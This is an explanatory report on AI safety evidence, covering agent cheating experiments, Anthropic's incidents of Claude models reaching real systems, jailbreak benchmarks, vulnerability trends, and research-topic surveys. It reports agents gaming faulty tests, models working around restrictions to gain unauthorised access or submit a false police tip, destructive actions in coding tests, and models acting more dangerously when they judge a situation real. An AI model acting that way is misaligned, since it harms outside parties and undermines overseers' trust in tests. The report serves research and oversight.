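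Some agents worked alone, while others could see a record of their teammates' submissions. Across several experiments, the share of agents that cheated depended heavily on what they saw.

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No other agent's work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, which an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |

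The third row is the most worrying for anyone who supervises teams of agents, because cheating spread even when the reviewer caught it. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats then cheated too.

Vaid also traced part of the cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that had not seen others cheat, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions included that sentence, compared with four of 68 when they did not.

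Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 larger networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But when these agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

The experiments also suggest defences. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. The number fell to 12 after one warning from an honest agent, and to 2 after two warnings. The choice of model also mattered. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. These results are relevant to tractability because they identify things developers could change.

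### Why test results are not rates of harm

The 94% applies only to agents that face a faulty test and have just seen a teammate get away with cheating. Estimating how often agents cheat at work would also require knowing how often they encounter that situation. Vaid acknowledges planting the first cheat in most experiments and using only programming problems.

Suppose, for illustration, that one task in 1,000 has a faulty test, and that the agent can see an accepted cheat in a tenth of those cases. If agents cheat in 94% of the cases where they can see one and 4% of the faulty-test cases where they can't, they would cheat on about 13 of every 100,000 tasks. A company that runs 1,000 tasks a day would get about one cheat a week, and one that runs 10 million a day would get about 1,300 a day. The 94% and the 4% come from the experiment, but the other inputs have to come from records of actual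 use.

Tests that target bad behaviour will naturally find far more of it than monitoring that covers all of a model's outputs. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published results, reports that Claude Mythos Preview took destructive actions in 18–25% of trials in one set of coding tests. Anthropic's automated monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its outputs. These rates measure different behaviours, so the ratio between them isn't meaningful.

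Even when the count of events is firm, the rate can vary widely depending on the denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet.

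Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of one incident per 47,000 transcripts. After finding a fourth case, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious, so the four cases amount to about one per 120 million. Neither rate measures the risk to a customer, because the smaller set consists of tests in which Claude was supposed to attack something, and the larger one includes a great many transcripts with no sign of internet access.

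### When tests reached real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a milder group of cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four categories: exploiting a flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around access restrictions to reach data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool.

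Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that when a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the university's server and used it to finish the calculation. In another case, an unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Anthropic describes most of the reported cases as "persistence", meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

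According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it submitted a form on a police page about an unsolved killing, suggesting it might have information. Search Engine Journal adds that the tip mentioned someone matching "the description", although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

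The police marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police in October, and they called the delay unacceptable.

Outside observers would probably never have identified this incident. The police had the tip in their records but didn't know that an AI system had sent it. A developer's transcripts can supply that information if the developer searches them and shares what it finds.

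Anthropic calls the real-world impact of the known cases minimal, which is fair for a tip that landed in a spam folder. The behaviour is still a useful warning, because an agent that works around obstacles could do much more damage with access to a company's payments or a hospital's records. Anthropic responded by cutting off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, which protects outsiders during tests but not when customers connect the same models to the internet.

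### Safety scores under attack

Standard safety tests have become so easy that they no longer separate the leading models. Stanford HAI reports that most models released in 2024 and 2025 scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on HELM Safety, a set of tests for problems such as social bias and helping users harass others.

A newer benchmark, AILuminate, compares how AI systems perform in ordinary use and under deliberate attack. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime and child exploitation, and gives each system one of five grades from "Poor" to "Excellent". In ordinary use, most systems scored "Good" or "Very Good". The testers then tried jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Nearly every system's score fell, some by a full grade or more.

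A model's score for ordinary use is a poor guide to how it will respond to a criminal. Readers can't use the attack test to choose a safer model, though, because it is still a trial version that identifies systems only by number.

AI models' safety rules have become harder to bypass. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute's experts needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak (a general way around a model's safety rules) in one generation of models and several hours in the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. But every system they tested remained vulnerable in some way.

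### Twice as many flaws

Security researchers give each publicly known software flaw an identifier called a CVE. Abdullahi's *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) reports that the yearly count passed 100,000 in November. According to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 100,222 by 13 November, while another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of the flaws, and that share has stayed stable.

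Even if the share of flaws that are exploited stays at 1.4%, defenders face about twice as many exploited flaws as the year before, up from about 670 of 48,150 to about 1,400 of 100,222. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its list of exploited ones in 2026, which is close to that estimate.

A stricter list, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, shows a much smaller rise. NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026) reports that the number of flaws CISA confirmed hackers had used rose from 245 in 2025 to 283 so far in 2026. If the second figure covers ten months, the yearly pace is about 340, up 39%. CISA's list may miss attacks that VulnCheck records, and evidence of an attack often surfaces months later. The doubling is therefore a reasonable estimate from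 VulnCheck's data, but it has not been established for attacks in general. The number of victims may not have doubled either, since attackers may use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands.

The total is also weak evidence of whether software has become less secure. Most flaws existed before anyone catalogued them, so a jump in the count can mean that people searched harder, just as a jump in AI incidents can reflect closer press attention. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI-assisted searching, though far fewer flaws are formally credited to AI. NDTV reports that VulnCheck counted 1,061 such flaws in the first half of the year, and that nobody knows AI's precise share.

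So far AI seems to have helped people find flaws more than it has helped them attack, according to a VulnCheck researcher cited in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026). But attackers are getting faster. Clubic reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. In one case, someone tried to exploit a flaw in a supermarket refrigeration controller an hour and 40 minutes after it appeared in the US flaw database. The shorter delay is better evidence of urgency than the 100,000 total because it directly reduces the time defenders have to respond.

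### Is the shortage in research or in repair?

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of software flaws that its AI has found. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reported a critical review of the ledger by VulnCheck. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the 5,083 had a recorded fix.

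Given those numbers, finding another hundred flaws would mostly add to the backlog. The 4% figure probably understates how quickly maintainers fix flaws, since some reports must be recent and the ledger may lag behind the actual fixes. But even if maintainers had fixed five times as many flaws as the ledger shows, the backlog would be large.

Large companies have greatly increased their output of fixes. The figures below come from NDTV.

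| Product or company | Fixes in 2025 | Fixes in 2026 so far | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chrome, on computers | 270 | 3,686 | 13.7-fold |
| Microsoft, fixes that users must install | 1,209 | 4,265 | 3.5-fold |
| Oracle | 1,379 | 3,561 | 2.6-fold |

Small open-source projects have no such workforce. In January, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, ended its rewards for reporting flaws because AI-generated reports were overwhelming his team.

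A published fix also protects only the devices that install it. NDTV reports that about one in five Android devices browsing the web in India runs a version that no longer gets Google's critical system fixes. The maker of the refrigeration controller stopped issuing fixes for it in March, so anyone who owns one has to replace it or keep it off the open internet.

Research could speed up part of this work by producing better tools to discard false reports, write fixes and check that a fix doesn't break anything else. But paying maintainers and replacing old equipment are not research problems, and a funder who wants fewer successful attacks may do more good by funding these. The ledger is good evidence that repair lags behind discovery, but it gives little reason to think the world needs more people searching for flaws in ordinary software.

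### A weakness found in time

Finding a flaw is more valuable before a system is in use, because its designers can change or drop the system more easily. HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme designed to withstand attacks from future quantum computers. A digital signature proves that a message comes from its stated sender. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years.

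Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack on a cryptographic scheme in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. Several copies of the model worked together, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. The key idea involved a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind the scheme. One copy dismissed the idea as infeasible before another found a way to use it.

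For the small HAWK-256 keys, the expected work needed for an attack fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break, but HAWK would now need keys twice as long for the same security, which removed much of its appeal. Leiden University, whose researchers helped design HAWK, acknowledges the flaw in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (2026).

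No product used HAWK, so nobody had to replace it. If it had become a standard, the same discovery ten years later could have forced companies around the world to change their software. This research was urgent in the strict sense because its value depended on finishing before HAWK was adopted. The case doesn't prove that too few people were reviewing HAWK. NIST holds such competitions to expose weak candidates, and weaknesses had surfaced late before. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier round, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop.

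Checking results may soon be harder than producing them. In a second project, Claude improved an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Claude took a week to find the method, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it from start to finish.

### Are the tests too artificial?

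Model tests are better evidence of what a model can do than of how often it will behave badly. A model that breaks into a simulated network has the skills to do so, even if real defenders might have stopped it. But sceptics rightly object that testers build strange situations and push models towards bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often models would behave that way in ordinary use.

A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog argues that invented scenarios are useful because a concrete example of an agent altering records or hiding a code change helps developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. The post adds that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on an earlier test in which models resorted to blackmail. Progress on a well-known test is only moderate evidence of safer behaviour elsewhere, because a developer can train a model to pass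 it.

Artificial tests can also make models look too safe if the models behave better when they suspect a test. The Jerusalem Post, citing TechCrunch, reports that models from several developers behaved more dangerously when they concluded that a situation was real. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the behaviour, since those runs may have differed in other ways.

The four break-ins are a reason to take models' behaviour in simulations seriously, because companies can't rely on an agent to recognise when its actions have real consequences. In these incidents, Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and took actions that would have been harmless in the simulation its instructions described.

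### What developers choose to publish

AI companies run many of the tests themselves and decide which results to publish. Stanford HAI checked which benchmark results developers had published for seven leading models. The developers had published 36 of 63 possible results on nine benchmarks of general ability, but only five of 63 on nine benchmarks of safety and related qualities. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model with results on more than two of the safety benchmarks.

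The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose about their models, also fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Someone comparing models can therefore learn a lot about how well they do mathematics and coding, but little about which are safer.

Stanford HAI points out that companies run internal evaluations and attack their own models to look for weaknesses, but seldom report the results on a common scale. The missing results therefore don't show that companies neglect safety. Some measures also depend on context, so a fairness test designed for hiring software may be useless for medical diagnosis. And if most models score above 0.90 on a shared test, publishing the score would add little information.

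These are good reasons not to treat an empty cell as a failed test. They don't explain why there are so few public results for jailbreak resistance, which testers can measure in much the same way on any chatbot.

Companies sometimes publish results that embarrass them, as Anthropic did with the false police tip. Publishing such results can make a company look worse than one that never searches its transcripts.

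Outside testing is a more reliable remedy. Government institutes can publish results that a developer would prefer to keep quiet. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models, although OpenAI's o3-pro was left out because it wasn't compatible with Anthropic's testing tools.

Anthropic also agreed to let METR investigate the four break-ins, with access to Anthropic employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. While gathering material for METR, Anthropic's staff came across transcripts of the fourth case, which the company's first search had missed.

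## Which safety and security problems receive the least research?

Conference papers on AI safety have multiplied since 2019, but nearly three-quarters of them concern four topics. People disagree about which problems get almost no attention, partly because they count different research and partly because they differ on which harms matter most.

### What the conference papers cover

The three-conference tracker sorted its 2,328 safety papers into 17 topics, giving each paper only one.

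| Topic | What it involves | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Making models withstand inputs designed to fool them | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 |
| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers against misuse | 199 |
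| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI whose work people can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Testing for abilities such as hacking | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching models for signs of trouble | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Problems that arise when AI systems interact | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that hide their aims or mislead people | 34 |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 27 |
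| Policy and governance | Laws, standards and institutions | 26 |
| Control | Limiting the damage from a model that works against its operators | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predicting AI progress and planning for it | 8 |
| Model organisms | Training models to misbehave in order to study them | 5 |
| Biorisk | AI's possible help with biological weapons | 3 |
| AI welfare | Whether AI systems have interests that matter | 2 |

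If the next 1,000 safety papers followed the same pattern, about 280 would be on interpretability and four on control. But the pattern has changed before. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Research on scheming, monitoring and dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing.

Counts for the smallest topics depend considerably on who classifies the papers. Across ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, Silva found 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk combined, or 1.3% of safety papers. The tracker has 101 on the same four topics, or 4.3%. The tracker also includes 2026, which accounts for a large part of its collection, and has no equivalent of Silva's category for "harm and trustworthiness evaluations", which holds another 91 papers. These topics are small in both counts, but neither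 count gives a reliable figure for any one of them.

Silva overstates the gap in concluding that safety researchers rarely study the catastrophic risks cited in the public case for the field. Many people who study interpretability or oversight hope to catch a dangerous model before it does harm. A paper that looks inside a model for signs of deception could be classified under either interpretability or deception, but it would count towards Silva's 28 only if classified under deception.

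### Research that conferences miss

The tracker omits reports, preprints and blog posts, which distorts its counts most for the smallest topics. Adding nine missing reports on control would double that topic's count, while adding nine on interpretability would raise its count by 1.4%.

Control also looks much less neglected when measured by funding, because Redwood Research, which received the $70 million grant, works mainly on control. Biorisk research is even harder to judge from publications, because researchers may keep their most important findings private to avoid helping someone make a weapon.

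A topic's absence from conferences can still be a problem. If control research appears only in the reports of a few specialist groups, the many newcomers outside the safety organisations may not contribute to it or criticise it.

### What companies and universities study

Once a company releases an AI system, millions of people may use it in ways that its tests didn't cover. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) argue in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that researchers pay too little attention to what happens after release. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a language model to identify 1,178 of these papers as being about safety and reliability. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they divided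 credit in proportion to each institution's share of the authors.

The companies focused on alignment and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did far more of the work on ethics and bias. Strauss and colleagues searched the titles and abstracts of all the papers for words related to eight areas where AI in everyday use could do harm.

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
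|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 28 | 24 |
| Persuasion, addiction and flattery | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

These areas account for about 6% of the universities' papers and 4% of the companies'. These are shares of all generative AI research, so they look misleadingly small next to the field's other figures. Safety and reliability research of every kind made up only 12% of the universities' papers and 16% of the companies'.

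The keywords also make the counts rough. The search for medical papers used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper that mentioned only patients. But any paper with the word "financial" in its abstract counted under finance, though only 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability.

The universities published 2.3 times as many papers on generative AI as the companies overall. They published nearly seven times as many on misinformation, but only slightly more on accuracy. This fits a commercial explanation, since invented facts drive customers away, while misinformation mostly harms people who aren't customers.

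Strauss and colleagues attribute this gap to commercial incentives and a view of existential risk that places the danger in the model itself. Their data cover what researchers published, but not why. Commercial incentives also can't easily explain why universities do so little of this research. A likelier reason is that outside researchers can't see companies' records of how people use their systems. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers access to these records, with legal protection for companies that take part.

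This gap may have narrowed somewhat since the sample ended. OpenAI, for example, published figures on conversations about suicide seven months later. Companies may also have studied these problems without publishing the results.

### Attacks and defences

*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the field rewards people more for breaking AI systems than for protecting them. Zhang labelled the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy research as attacks, defences or neither, according to each paper's main contribution. Removing duplicates left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a further set of surveys, the average ratio was 2.15 to 1.

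The second figure overstates the imbalance. It averages the ratios from 15 surveys, so a short, lopsided survey counts as much as a long, balanced one. Adding up the papers in those surveys gives 627 on attacks and 374 on defences, or 1.7 to 1. The average also leaves out a survey on making models forget parts of their training data, which cites 14 attacks and 68 defences. Including it lowers the combined ratio to 1.45 to 1.

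The first figure depends heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. A review of one kind of attack cites 172 papers on attacks and five on defences, while a review of methods that mathematically guarantee a model's robustness cites 19 on attacks and 162 on defences. Counting duplicates, all 16 reviews together cite 1.4 attack papers for every defence paper. Leaving out the first review lowers this ratio to 1.1, and leaving out the second raises it to 1.9.

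The ratio of attacks to defences differs more clearly between types of conference. Among the papers the 16 reviews cited, those from security conferences included 2.1 attacks for every defence. The ratio at AI conferences was close to even, and NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each had slightly more defences than attacks. So security researchers seem to favour attacks, but this preference doesn't extend to all AI research.

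Zhang's explanation is that reviewers hold papers on defences to a higher standard than papers on attacks. Researchers can publish an attack that breaks one version of one model, but to publish a defence they have to show that it works on many models, against attackers who adapt to it, without making the models slow or useless. Universities can also demonstrate an attack in a laboratory more easily than they can redesign a company's hardware.

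Zhang admits that reviewers choose which papers to cite, and that recent papers are underrepresented. The sample may also miss parts of safety, alignment and governance research. Companies keep many defences secret, so published papers could describe few defences even if the companies' products use many. Zhang also does not propose a specific way to change the incentives.

There is also a reasonable case for studying attacks first, because nobody can design a good defence against an unknown threat. Zhang replies that researchers have already spent years mapping some kinds of attack, and that the gap widened as the field grew. A stronger objection is that many defences already exist but organisations can't or won't use them. If so, engineers who put existing defences into products would help more than further defence papers would. Zhang largely accepts this and asks for more support for defence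 in general, including deployment and maintenance.

### Competing claims about overlooked harms

Silva argues that safety research ignores racial harm. Of the 2,182 safety papers in the sample, eight mention race in the title or abstract, and none names Black communities. At four machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), 30 of the 3,307 papers on safety or ethics focus on race.

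Part of this result follows from Silva's definitions, which class most research on social bias as ethics. Silva acknowledges this and adds measures that don't depend on the labels. Across all ten conferences, only three of the 254 papers that focus on race describe the harm in the language of safety. More than half of the 254 appeared at three ethics conferences that published just 2.5% of the papers in the sample.

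Several of the papers found that filters for toxic language or hate speech, which developers use to make AI safer, work badly for speakers of African American English. The papers present these findings as ethics research, so people who build safety filters may never see them. Roytburg and Miller found that 83% of collaborations in their network of safety and ethics researchers were within one of the two fields.

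Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that deskilling (the loss of abilities that people stop practising) and addiction to chatbots also get too little research. They found that ten of about 18,000 articles at the leading AI conferences in 2025 were on threats to cognition and mental health. They found none on deskilling in any year they searched, and only two on addiction.

The conference count used the keywords "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation" for deskilling, which would miss a paper on whether students still learn to write. The matches also were not checked by hand. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be less than 1% of the articles. But much of the relevant research appears in medical, psychology and education journals, so total research on deskilling is larger than the conference count suggests, even if AI developers rarely contribute to it.

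Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh take a broader view of AI safety, describing it as a continuation of safety engineering in areas such as aviation and medicine. In their review, the largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, including a few papers on extinction. The search terms included "robust", which partly explains why so many papers were on noisy data, and the search ended in November 2023. The review is therefore poor evidence of how safety researchers divide their time today, though it is good evidence that people have long worked on ordinary AI failures.

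*From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) objects that a focus on extinction pushes aside engineers who already know how to make complicated systems safe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) likewise argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and other risks. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh still consider existential risk an important subject, so a broader field needn't drop it.

### The reply from those who put catastrophe first

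Some researchers think the worst outcomes should come first. Silva quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who said that other problems would not matter if everyone were dead, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks machines replacing humans is a more serious threat than discrimination.

Their argument depends on how likely such a catastrophe is and how far research would lower the risk. A researcher might do more good by fixing a biased medical system this year than by working on a tiny risk that nobody knows how to reduce. Someone who thinks the risk is substantial and that present research can lower it has good reason to conclude the opposite.

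Critics often add that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks this claim into steps and finds several unsupported. One step is that warnings about extinction encourage investment in AI. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it both attracted investors and made more people worry about extinction. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms.

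An informal review of five kinds of evidence, none of them conclusive, found some reason to think that attention to existential risk had not reduced the attention or resources given to present harms. Its author later decided that the dispute over whether existential risk distracts from present harms was unimportant, because people who agreed on the size of each risk would have little left to argue about.

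Roytburg and Miller also describe the objection that ethics researchers sometimes ask for "justice" or "inclusivity" without saying what an engineer should change. This objection concerns tractability, and it applies to some ethics research more than to other work in the field. For example, engineers can measure how often a filter wrongly flags a dialect as toxic and try to correct it.

### When does a low count show neglect?

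A low number of papers on a problem shows neglect only if the problem is important enough to deserve more work. Suppose researchers publish ten papers on a problem that causes the loss of 1,000 years of healthy life annually, and 600 on one that causes the loss of 100,000. The first has one paper for every 100 healthy years lost, and the second has one for every 167. If importance is measured by years of healthy life, the second problem is more neglected, even though it has 60 times as many papers.

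The main uncertainty about deskilling is how much harm it does. More than a billion people use generative AI, so even a small average loss of ability could add up to a large total. But Chalkidis and Søgaard accept that calculators do little or no harm to adults who already know arithmetic. If chatbots are like calculators in this respect, a handful of papers on deskilling may be enough.

Some early evidence is more worrying. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe an observational study in which doctors became worse at examining patients' bowels after regularly using AI assistance. In a trial with almost 1,000 consultants, those who had AI did better on data science tasks but worse on technical questions about those tasks. Most other studies rely on self-reports at one point in time, so they can't show whether AI weakened people's thinking or people who already thought less critically used it more.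 A reasonable next step would be to follow people over several years and measure their skills directly. This would be useful even if it showed that the problem was small.

The importance of racial harm is much better established. Silva cites studies showing that a health algorithm in use referred too few Black patients for extra care, that face-analysis systems made more errors on some groups, and that language models judged people by their dialect. The count of 30 papers is the weaker part of this case because it covers only four conferences, and the full sample contains more than eight times as many. Race-focused ethics papers rose from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025, though their share of ethics research stayed about the same.

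More papers of the same kind might not help much if hospitals and companies ignore existing findings. The case for more research is strongest where machine-learning engineers can change the system themselves. If a safety filter blocks harmless messages in African American English, its developers need to find out why and build one that doesn't. Most people with those skills publish at the four conferences where Silva found so few papers.

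## What do experts conclude, and how much evidence is enough?

Most AI researchers think society should give safety research a higher priority. Groups of experts differ more than tenfold in how likely they think AI is to cause a catastrophe, but funders don't have to settle that disagreement before supporting research. Research costs little compared with the largest possible harms, so it can be worth funding even if a catastrophe is fairly unlikely.

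### What AI researchers say

The largest survey of AI researchers is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. The emails reached 18,459 working addresses, and 2,778 people (15%) replied.

Nearly half of them (1,329) answered a question about how much society should prioritise AI safety research, "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Safety research meant research mainly aimed at minimising the potential risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. On a scale from "much less" to "much more", 70% of respondents chose "more" or "much more".

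In 2016, 49% of 167 respondents gave one of those answers, and in the summer of 2022, 68% of 263 did. Nearly all of the measured growth in support came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the later rise from 68% to 70% could easily be chance.

The survey question didn't ask what should get less money or attention in exchange for more safety research, so the 70% figure doesn't show how much more respondents would want if other things had to be cut. They were also judging the field in 2023, when safety made up 1.5% of papers at three leading conferences. By 2026 the share was 8.3%, and some of them may now be satisfied with the amount of safety research. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 survey, with results still to come.

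Respondents were less convinced that the work is urgent. Grace and colleagues asked about a problem raised by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that an advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those asked, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. They may have expected it to become easier to study later, or doubted that anyone could make much progress.

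Researchers can support safety research without wanting AI progress to slow down. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one. More than half (55%) thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Researchers with that view could still want more work on the risks they consider real.

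Opinion may have shifted since. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had written AI papers in October 2026, and according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026), which apparently describes the same survey, puts the share who favour slowing or stopping at more than half. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. About six respondents said that AI far better than the best human experts already existed, so respondents may have understood the terms differently.

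### Who answers, and how well they predict

Only 15% of the people surveyed replied, so overall support depends heavily on the views of the other 85%. Of those who replied, 70% favoured more safety research. Overall support would fall to 50% if only about 46% of those who didn't reply favoured it. That is a large gap between the two groups, but it would be possible if the survey had mainly attracted people who worry about AI.

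Grace and colleagues tried to prevent response bias. They kept the invitation vague about the subject and offered respondents $50, after a trial showed that payment brought in more replies. Only about 10% of respondents said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so campaigners did not dominate the sample. Checks found no large response bias. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both fund AI safety, paid for the survey, but the questions and anonymised data are public, so critics can check the analysis.

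Selection has a much larger effect when surveys recruit people because they work on AI risk. The estimates below come from four groups.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 88 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same forecasting project, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| 2,704 AI researchers, 2023 | AI that outperforms people at every task has extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction | 5% |
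| 59 leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |

The medians aren't strictly comparable, because the questions differ and the wording in the last row doesn't single out AI. Still, the people who work on these risks professionally give the highest figure. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) similarly reports that the AI experts least familiar with safety research are also the least concerned about catastrophe. A survey taken at one point in time can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to learn them.

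How a question is worded can matter even more than who answers it. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are probably less easily swayed, but wording affects their answers too. In the 2023 survey, they gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation instead, they gave the same chance by 2116.

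Experts have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has already scored 33% on one version of the test. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics, and AI has since solved several famous ones. These errors are a reason to distrust predictions that AI advances are far off. They are weaker evidence about how dangerous AI is, because an expert can underestimate AI's abilities and still overestimate the harm it will cause.

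### What specialists would work on first

Specialists can be more useful for choosing between research topics than for estimating the chance of extinction. In 2025, 53 of them rated the importance and tractability of 105 technical research areas for IAPS's *Expert Survey*, though each person rated only some of the areas. Tests for dangerous abilities and better oversight of AI agents received high ratings, and every area on interactions between AI systems ranked in the top 30.

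Those priorities look quite different from what researchers publish. Dangerous-capability tests and multi-agent safety account for 100 of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference tracker, or 4.3%. This mismatch is better evidence of neglect than a low paper count alone, because the specialists also judged whether the work was important and could succeed. But the sample was small and covered some areas much better than others, so a difference of a few places in the ranking means little.

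GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a larger study, which covered harms instead of research topics. MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries about 24 risks. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm. The specialists judged that 18 of the risks were each more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe if current trends continued, and that reasonable, cost-effective countermeasures would reduce that number to five.

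The researchers warn against combining the 18 risks into one probability because the categories overlap. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid, for instance, could count under both cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities. Treating the risks as independent, each with exactly a 10% chance, would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but that figure doesn't account for the overlap.

The drop from 18 risks to five suggests that the specialists think the problem can be at least partly solved. It is weaker evidence that more research is needed, since many of the countermeasures may already exist and need only money or political support. The count also doesn't show how much the countermeasures would reduce each risk, because a risk that fell from 11% to 9% would have dropped off the list.

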